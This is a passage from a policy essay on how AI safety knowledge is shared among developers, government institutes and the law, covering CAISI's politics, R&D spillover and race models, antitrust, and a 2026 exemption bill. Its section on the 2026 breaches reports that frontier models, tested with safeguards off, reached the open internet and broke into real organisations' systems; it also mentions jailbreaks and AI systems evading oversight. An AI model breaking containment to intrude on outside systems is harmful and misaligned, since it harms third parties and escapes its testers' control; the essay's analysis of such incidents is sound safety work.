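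The third advantage is that public research can reach every developer. A warning on the Frontier Model Forum's channel goes to six companies, but SpaceXAI, Cohere, a Chinese laboratory or a university can all download Inspect and read the study of protein models. This advantage applies much more to methods and general findings than to specific flaws. When the institute's researchers found dozens of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, they worked with those two companies on repairs. Publishing working jailbreaks would have been reckless. Open publication therefore can't replace the companies' private channel for urgent warnings.

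### Pay, models and procurement

Government institutes have recruited senior AI researchers despite the usual objection that the state can't pay enough to attract them. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that leading AI researchers in industry could earn close to $1 million a year, far more than an agency can offer. Yet UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment. Some people will evidently take a large pay cut for this work. An institute that needs a hundred or so specialists can find enough of them, but a regulator that needed a thousand probably couldn't.

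Hiring from industry also calls for caution, because former colleagues may trust one another too much. But an institute that refused to hire from the companies would have few people who knew how the latest models work.

The institutes' dependence on the companies for models is harder to fix with money. OpenAI was among the companies that promised the British institute access in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but Haven could not establish whether OpenAI had allowed any tests before release. That December the British and American institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that they had run before its launch. Access has since become much more regular without any law requiring it, which counts in favour of voluntary agreements. But the companies wanted governments to trust them during this period, and a company that grew tired of unwelcome findings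 could end the arrangement. That gives an institute a reason to keep the companies happy, even if no one asks it to soften a report.

Slow procurement seems to be less of a problem, at least in Britain. Public bodies often take months to buy equipment, and AI models change every few weeks. But UK AISI's founders designed it to work like a start-up inside government, and its priority access to public supercomputers should spare it from buying all its own computing power. CAISI's reliance on a loan to supplement its budget suggests it is more constrained, though more by the amount of money than by the speed of spending it.

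### CAISI under changing political control

The Biden administration created the American institute in late 2023 without an act of Congress. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials later renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan.

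The US government announced a change of priorities when it renamed its institute CAISI in June 2025, but two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had carried on testing and researching frontier models as before. Britain renamed its own institute in the same year, and it kept growing. The renaming is therefore rather weak evidence that politics had damaged the American institute.

The events of 2026 are stronger evidence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few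 months.

CAISI also had little say when the government made its most drastic decision about a model. About two weeks after Trump signed the June order, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When its chief executive refused, the administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide because it could not block only foreign users. The Commerce Department lifted the last of the controls on 30 June (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but according to Transformer its findings had little influence on the decision. The decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

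The American government had the power to take a model off the market and an institute with the expertise to judge whether it should, but it didn't connect the two. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself."

By November the institute, now under its third name, still had no permanent head, and NIST's director was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear officials will now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could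 happen, since a president who values the institute's advice may still prefer to receive it privately.

### Whether a law would help

UK AISI began under a Conservative government and has gained staff and money since Labour won the 2024 election, so a change of government doesn't always wreck this kind of research. But the institute is part of a ministry, and it has done well in large part because successive ministers liked it. A minister who didn't could cut its budget or narrow its work.

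Several US lawmakers want Congress to establish CAISI in law and increase its funding. In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would do this and authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would be ten times its regular allocation. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years, and Transformer reports that this provision left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also establish CAISI in law but raise its funding only to $20 million, the most that a House spending limit allows.

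Authorisation permits Congress to spend money, but Congress must still vote to provide it each year. A law would make it much harder for an administration to abolish the institute. It would have saved Burns's job only if it also protected the director from dismissal, and kept the assessments public only if it required publication. Lawmakers may get another chance in January, when Democrats take the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the industry group Chamber of Progress is already pressing the incoming Congress to act.

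### The international network

In November 2024, governments founded a network of institutes that now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members too dropped "Safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

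The members mostly agree on methods. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, which explains how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to show its full ability, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods let one institute build on another's results, but a Kenyan or Japanese institute still has to negotiate for access to an unreleased American model.

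Cooperation between institutes in different countries can also keep some research public when one government restricts publication. In July 2026, after the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, UK AISI posted a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its website. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. The White House had no reason to hide this result, so it is only weak evidence that the arrangement would keep an unfavourable finding about an American model public.

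## Whether companies left to themselves share too little

UK AISI can give its methods away because it has no product to protect. A company that publishes a better safeguard hands it to its competitors. The usual argument for pooling starts there:

1. Knowledge about AI safety is useful to every developer, whoever finds it.
2. The company that finds it pays for the work.
3. Its rivals can then use the knowledge without paying.
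4. Companies therefore produce too little of it, and share too little of what they produce.

Economists call safety knowledge a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to charge them for it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe a problem in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it will gain by refusing. He expects that sharing methods would avoid duplicated work and raise the minimum standard across the industry, and that sharing reports of accidents and near-misses would stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes.

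### How well the premises hold

Some safety knowledge is useful to everyone, but a lot of it needs adapting first. Anthropic's automated tests, for example, did not fully work as intended on OpenAI's models. A warning about a flaw that several companies have in common does not need adapting.

A company pays for its own research, often heavily, but sharing a finding adds little expense. Writing a two-page warning takes an afternoon. The bigger obstacles are that the warning may embarrass the company or reveal how advanced an unreleased model is, and that company lawyers may worry about competition law. More research funding would not remove these obstacles.

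The weakest premise is that rivals benefit without contributing, since a company can keep many of its findings to itself and may profit from doing so. In *AI & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021), Hua and Belfield argue that AI companies compete on responsible development and that those falling short can suffer badly. Their example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. If they are right, companies have a commercial reason to invest in safety without any agreement. But a company that sells itself as the safe choice loses that advantage once its competitors are equally safe, so its reason for doing the research is also a reason to withhold the results.

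Producing too little and sharing too little are therefore different problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### The shared cost of an accident

Hua and Belfield also say that every company can benefit from sharing information about incidents. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers and lawmakers may turn against all AI companies, so each has a selfish reason to warn the others.

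An example with invented figures shows when this reason is strong enough to make a company share. Suppose a serious accident at any one of six companies would cost each of the six $10 million in lost business, and a warning would cut the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. The warning is then worth $1 million to each company and $6 million to all six. The company that holds it will share it if sharing costs that company less than $1 million in embarrassment or lost advantage. If sharing costs $3 million, the company will not share the warning, even though the group would have gained $3 million overall.

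So companies are likely to share warnings willingly when they give up little by doing so, and rarely when they give up a lot. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which is mainly a system for warnings. A company may also gain some of a rival's customers after the rival has an accident, which further weakens its motive to warn the rival.

Competition can make expensive sharing even rarer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on essential safety research much harder. That argument is about the United States and China, but companies that expect a large reward for finishing first face a similar temptation.

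### What happens to research when it leaks

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how two rival firms behave when each one's research partly benefits the other. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and a fraction β of one firm's saving reaches its rival for free. At β = 0 nothing leaks, and at β = 1 everything does.

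The firms may set their research levels separately, each looking to its own profit, or jointly, to maximise their combined profit. Either way they go on competing for sales. Research per firm, x, comes to:

- Separate choice: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Joint choice: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, A is the cost of a unit before any research, b is how quickly the price falls as output grows, and γ is how steeply the cost of research rises. The saving is what each firm gains from its own research plus what leaks to it from other firms' research. With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give the following figures.

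| Leakage (β) | Research per firm, separate choice | Research per firm, joint choice | Saving per firm, separate choice | Saving per firm, joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 2.86 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.00 |

When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the firm does research largely to take the rival's sales. Firms that decide together how much research to do count those lost sales as their own, so they do less. Once β, the share that leaks, passes 0.5, a firm's research lowers its rival's costs enough for the rival to expand. Firms deciding separately then hold back, and firms deciding together do more because they count the rival's gain as their own.

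Suppose two companies with a leakage of 0.2 agree to tell each other everything, but each still sets its own research budget. Leakage rises to 1, and research falls from 2.63 to 1.43 per company. Each company's total saving falls from 3.16 to 2.86, because both now do much less research. Under complete secrecy, they would save the same amount but spend four times as much on research. If they share everything and also set their budgets together, research rises to 4 per company and the saving to 8.

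Sharing alone can therefore reduce how much research companies do, and most of the benefit comes from companies deciding together how much to do. The forum's agreement of March 2025 provides for sharing but sets no research budgets. The forum's AI Safety Fund is a joint budget, but it is small for companies of this size. A public institute avoids the problem because a government sets its budget.

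In the 1988 paper, the spillover rate β stays below 1. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) interpret β = 1 as perfect communication, for example between firms with integrated laboratories. They also expect general, early-stage research to leak more than work on a specific product. For AI, that would make joint funding most valuable for basic work such as interpretability, and less valuable for tuning one company's filters.

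Effort does not always drop. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run joint and private projects at the same time, and in that model sharing information increases both kinds of research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their own analysis "very partial".

A model of cost-cutting research also fits AI safety only in part. Some safety work pleases customers, such as a filter that refuses fewer harmless requests. But much of it protects people who will never buy the product, so a company may do little of it even when none of its results leak to rivals. A rival's cheaper production always takes sales from a firm, whereas a rival's safer AI model may spare it some of the public anger after an accident. The figures thus probably overstate both how much safety research companies would do separately and how much sharing would discourage them. They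 also leave out the possibility that the research itself makes firms behave more dangerously.

### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines that possibility with a model of two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing the race. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much a state minds losing.

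In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If a single use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, and they use only a weaker version if the one behind catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. So researchers who cut the risk of each use from 21% to 16% would make the race as a whole more dangerous. Only much larger cuts would make it safer than it was at 21%.

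This happens only when the competitors were holding back. If they already deploy the most powerful versions they have, which is more likely when enmity is higher, making those versions safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it would sometimes be better to share safety work only once it can reduce the risk substantially, or to concentrate on making a weaker version safe so that states choose that one instead. They don't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret.

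The condition matters for AI companies because they often release their newest models soon after finishing them, so better shared safeguards should reduce harm from ordinary chatbots. The worry applies more to abilities that companies hold back, such as the cyber abilities OpenAI offers only after a security review. If the forum's members shared a filter that stopped most attacks but not all, each might feel safe enough to release those abilities to everyone. Companies also face customers, courts and regulators, unlike the states in the draft.

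*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the sharing of a different kind of information, about how capable each competitor is. In its model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and disaster is more likely the less safety the winner kept.

For two teams at the greatest enmity, with capability ranging from 0 to 2 and safety from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

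- No team knows any team's capability, including its own: 0%.
- Each team knows only its own capability: 33%.
- Every team knows every team's capability: 42%.

A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay in front. But open information can become safer than private information when capability counts for less and the teams are less hostile. With enmity at 0.5 and capability ranging only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when teams know nobody's capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when each knows everyone's. Complete ignorance is still safest, but no real company is ignorant of its own progress.

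These results concern information about capabilities, so they do not count against sharing safeguards. They apply to the forum's exchange only where a report of a worrying ability hints at a member's progress. Yet Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing discoveries and merging projects to build trust and reduce enmity. Pooling could therefore lower the danger by making rivals less hostile, but also raise it by showing them how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later modelled races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

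A little evidence about real people comes from the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The game was idealised, so the result is weak evidence of how often a company would do this. But if the pattern holds, a safeguard from a rival won't be enough to make a losing company develop safely, because the company may understand the risk and take it anyway.

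### One method that fails everywhere

Companies that adopt the same safeguard also adopt its faults. Imagine four companies whose safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing against a new attack. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 34%, and the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If all four companies use the same safeguard, both chances are 10%.

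Whether a common safeguard is better or worse than separate ones depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a common safeguard cuts that person's chance of success from 34% to 10%. But if hospitals and power companies rely on AI models to defend their networks, they need some of those models to keep working, and a common safeguard creates a 10% chance of losing all of them at once, which is very bad. The real figures would be closer together because companies hire one another's staff and read the same papers, so their separate safeguards already share some weaknesses.

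Companies can avoid some of this by sharing what they learn about failures while still building different defences. Shared tests need the same caution, whoever writes them. If every developer relied on one institute's tests, they would all be unaware of any problems those tests missed.

### The breaches of 2026

The frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta shared a point of failure in Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. During its tests, models from all four developers reached the open internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. The developers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

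The events came to light in this order:

- **January:** An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems. Anthropic did not discover this until August.
- **April:** The earliest of three further incidents involving Anthropic's models took place.
- **May:** Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the separate Hugging Face break-in.
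- **23 and 24 July:** Anthropic began searching its own test records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found the three incidents within a day.
- **27 July:** Anthropic notified Irregular and set about notifying the affected organisations.
- **Late July:** Irregular told the affected developers.
- **30 July:** Anthropic published its findings. Meta's case became public in August and Google's in September.

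Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, in which Irregular had unintentionally given a fictional target the name of a real one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three different scenarios, so the broader common cause was probably internet access that should have been turned off. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) puts Meta's case in the same category but adds a caveat about the sourcing.

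If somebody had spotted the breach in January or the first one in April, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's tests in May. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault until late July. If that is right, the other companies could not have been warned in time, even under a fully open sharing agreement.

The news spread quickly once Anthropic did know. Anthropic told Irregular, a supplier it shared with the other developers, within four days of starting its search, and Irregular told those developers before the end of the month. It is not publicly known whether any of the warning also went through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. That channel might not have covered it, because the fault was in a tester's set-up and the agreement's categories mainly concern models and attacks on them.

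OpenAI's public account of its own incident also prompted Anthropic to look for similar ones and then urge all other AI laboratories to check their records. A private exchange among six companies might not have had that effect. Google spoke publicly later, confirming its breaches only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular had fixed the fault by then, so the delay probably endangered nobody in its tests. But developers and institutes that use other testers had less to learn from in the meantime.

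Irregular, too, timed its account to follow its customers' announcements. It now wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate, including a pre-agreed framework for sharing records of what models did.

Google has not made clear whether it noticed anything in May or learned of the breaches only when Irregular told it. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* dates Irregular's notice to late July, but that doesn't show whether Google already knew. If Google did know in May and kept quiet, the case would be a serious example of companies sharing too little. The date of Meta's breach is also unclear.

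On the known facts, this is a better example of companies searching too little than of companies sharing too little. The search was expensive. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The breaches were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations and usually late in a long run. Any of the four developers could have paid for a search that would have protected the other three, but none did until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to.

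Legal duties to report would have had the same limit as voluntary sharing because, as The Next Web points out, they begin only once a company knows there is something to report. Joint funding for monitoring would address the problem more directly, as would a public institute with access to several companies' test records. But running tests in government does not guarantee safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in UK AISI's incident the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

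## Competition law and the dispute over an exemption

AI companies also say they share so little because their lawyers won't let them. Agreements between rivals can draw scrutiny under competition law, so a researcher who wants to warn a competitor about a flaw may have to ask a lawyer first. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that, without official guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams would allow hardly any contact between ordinary employees of rival developers. A government institute doesn't have this problem because it doesn't compete with the companies. If fear of the law keeps companies from sharing, governments could increase sharing by changing the law, or by collecting the information themselves and passing it on.

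### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own doesn't break it, even if its rivals separately decide to do the same.

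Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without asking whether they did any good. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements between competitors to divide up a market or limit output usually get the same treatment. Courts weigh most other agreements case by case, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation.
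2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Mistakes are expensive. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned the society's rule that engineers could not discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to poor work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies therefore could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself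 was harmful, though they could still argue that their agreement made competition work better.

A shared safety test might pass on that ground, because it would help customers compare models. An agreement to slow development is harder to defend, because its supporters argue that competition is making companies careless, which is very close to the argument the engineers lost. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel of November 2026 thinks the 1978 ruling may stop courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

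European law has a similar prohibition but includes a written exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development". Companies are exempt if they prove that their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. A research partnership can often meet those conditions. A joint delay would be harder to justify, partly because much safety work protects people who never buy the product. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it has fined car makers for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhausts. American legislation wouldn't protect a developer from these rules when it sells in Europe.

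### Four kinds of cooperation

If a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models and sends them the wording, a court would almost certainly allow it, because each recipient decides for itself how to respond, nobody learns a price or a launch date, and every company's customers get a safer product. The legal risk arises when the sender adds information about its business plans. A developer that mentions it will fix the flaw before its launch in March has told its rivals when it plans to launch, and if such remarks became routine, companies could use the security channel to coordinate launches.

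Sharing a research method, such as a new way to detect deception in a model, will usually be lawful too, because the companies avoid paying for the same work twice. But companies also compete through research. If they agreed to drop their separate projects, they might do less research in total, as happens in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when little of each firm's work leaks to the others. A shared method may also reveal how an unreleased model works. A joint project with a defined subject and named researchers carries less risk than an open-ended promise to share everything.

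A common test threshold raises the risk again, because the companies setting it are making a decision about one another's products. Courts generally accept industry standards, and one contributor to the Chamber's panel thought that a standards organisation could deal with AI safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1980, for example, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could be liable under competition law.

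For AI, the details of the threshold would matter a lot. Three large developers could choose a test that costs millions of dollars to run, which they could afford but a start-up could not. They could also set a low pass mark and agree not to try to do better. Publishing a test that any company can take, and letting each company decide what to do about its result, avoids most of these problems. But it also gives up much of the safety benefit, because a company that fails can still release its model.

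An agreement to delay a release carries the most risk. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court that saw it as a restriction on output could condemn it outright. If the court weighed it case by case instead, the companies would still have to overcome the 1978 ruling. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* raises the same concern about Amodei's September call for slower development, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the day he published it. The three chief executives' public support for slowing down is not in itself an agreement to do so, but if they then slowed at the same time, a plaintiff would quote their statements as evidence of one.

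An agreement among companies to delay releases could cause legal trouble even if the delay helps the government. Just Security describes a situation in which several companies are willing to give the government more than the 30 days in the executive order of June 2026, but each fears losing ground if it does so alone. They could all promise 90 days, but that would be an agreement between competitors to release later. A law requiring 90 days from every company would produce the same delay without a private agreement.

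### A club with early access

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving selected partners early access to Mythos, its model with unusually strong cyber abilities, so that they could strengthen their defences. Keeping the group small made misuse less likely, but a security company outside the group had to compete with insiders that had a better tool, and a bank outside it had to wait longer to find flaws in its own systems.

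A single company can usually choose its customers, so Anthropic ran little risk under section 1 as long as it picked the partners alone. Its position would be weaker if partners could keep their own competitors out. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a cooperative of newspapers, because its by-laws let members make it harder for their local rivals to join. A safety club needs some entry conditions because it handles dangerous material, but it should be able to justify each one by that danger, and an applicant's competition with a member would not be a valid reason.

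The legal risk grows when several developers run such programmes together. Limiting a new model to a small group of customers may delay foreign companies from copying it, but Just Security points out that a copier needs only one comparable model. If Anthropic restricts access and OpenAI does not, the copier will use OpenAI's model. The restriction therefore works only if the developers coordinate, which means rivals jointly decide who may buy their most advanced products. OpenAI avoided that problem with GPT-5.6, which it first released to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

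### The missing guidance

For more than two decades, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

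AI companies probably lost less from the withdrawal than this suggests. The guidelines were general and never mentioned AI safety. They offered "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition, but the main one covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together almost certainly have more. The withdrawal mattered mainly because it removed a published account of how the agencies would assess arrangements outside the safety zones.

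In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute were among those that asked the agencies to cover cooperation on AI safety. In September Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division was considering guidance. In mid-November the Chamber's contributors were still discussing whether the agencies should issue any, and none appears to have come out since.

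Several existing procedures offer partial protection:

- Research-venture registration comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must weigh a qualifying joint venture case by case, and a successful plaintiff gets its actual losses instead of three times as much. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover a joint pause. Just Security adds that it suits formal contracts better than quick, informal contact between researchers.
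- Business review letters tell companies whether the Justice Department expects to challenge a specific plan. They often take months. A letter can reassure the companies about the department, but private plaintiffs can still sue.
- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects voluntary agreements that the president initiates for national defence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. The government must usually publish the agreement and hold its meetings in public.

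President Trump has used section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy. The procedure would be far too slow for responding to a newly discovered jailbreak. It might suit a long programme of joint defence against model copying, and the public would learn more about that programme than about the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange. The procedure would also require a president willing to start it and officials who know enough about AI to judge whether it was necessary.

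### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption of a different kind. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that cooperate to reduce six risks:

- A hostile country, or a company it controls, steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. Just Security lists the countries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
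- An AI system gives substantial help to someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- An AI system disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- An AI system makes it much harder for the people responsible to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
- An AI system improves itself, or helps another to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of those harms.
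- Weak security lets someone get into an AI system without permission, either for a hostile country or with a substantial risk of the other harms.

These dangers are grave, but the list leaves out many others. Companies that wanted to share research on fraud, bad medical advice or the effect of chatbots on teenagers would still be subject to ordinary competition law.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, or that agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI. Either activity must have the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of the six risks, meaning that other purposes make up no more than an insubstantial part of it.

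That condition fits a warning about a jailbreak well but fits research methods less well, because a better method for controlling a model often makes a better product too. A developer that shared a technique for making models follow instructions would reduce a safety risk, but it would probably also improve its rivals' sales. Its lawyers couldn't be sure that a court would consider the effect on sales insubstantial.

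A company that is sued would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. A company that receives information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already restricts how recipients use what they learn, but the bill would give companies a strong reason to keep records showing that they complied.

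Before a delay or limit, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin a pause as soon as they had sent the notice. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, describes the duty as applying before any coordinated action, but the text of the bill requires notice only for delays and limits. That seems sensible, since having to notify the government before every warning would slow the warnings down.

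The department would have to keep the notice secret, which makes sense when the notice describes an unrepaired flaw. But the bill doesn't require the department to publish even a summary later, so a customer waiting for a model might never learn that its maker had agreed with rivals to hold it back.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop cooperation that breaks competition law. Companies would lose their protection if they failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the six risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough by itself, so the attorney general couldn't stop a sincere pause just because it kept prices high or shut out a competitor.

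In June, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, had proposed a similar exemption that gave the agencies a larger role, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would have sent notices to the FTC as well, and removed protection from companies that either agency found to be "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped both provisions. It also widened the protection for delays. The amendment covered exchanging information to coordinate delays, while the July bill covered making agreements about them.

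The July text has another weakness. It states that the protection for exchanging information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising or boycotts, but it has no such statement about agreements to delay or limit AI. The companies would still have to prove an exclusive safety purpose, which would catch an ordinary cartel. A joint version of Glasswing could be a harder case, because excluding certain customers would be part of the safety measure itself. Extending the statement to these agreements, with an exception for excluding dangerous customers, would make the bill safer without stopping any of the cooperation its sponsors describe.

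### The precedent in cybersecurity

Companies once had the same worry about sharing information about computer security threats. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers were advising companies against it, and said that competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing. They meant technical material such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, not prices, customers or business plans. The statement could not stop private plaintiffs from suing. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which created an exemption for such sharing.

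| | 2014 statement | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Explains how the agencies see existing law | Creates an exemption | Would create an exemption |
| Protection from private suits | None, though courts may find it persuasive | Yes, for covered sharing | Yes, if the company proves its case |
| What it covers | Technical information about cyber threats | Threat information, defensive measures and related help | Information and help on six AI risks, and agreements to delay or limit AI |
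| End date | None | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

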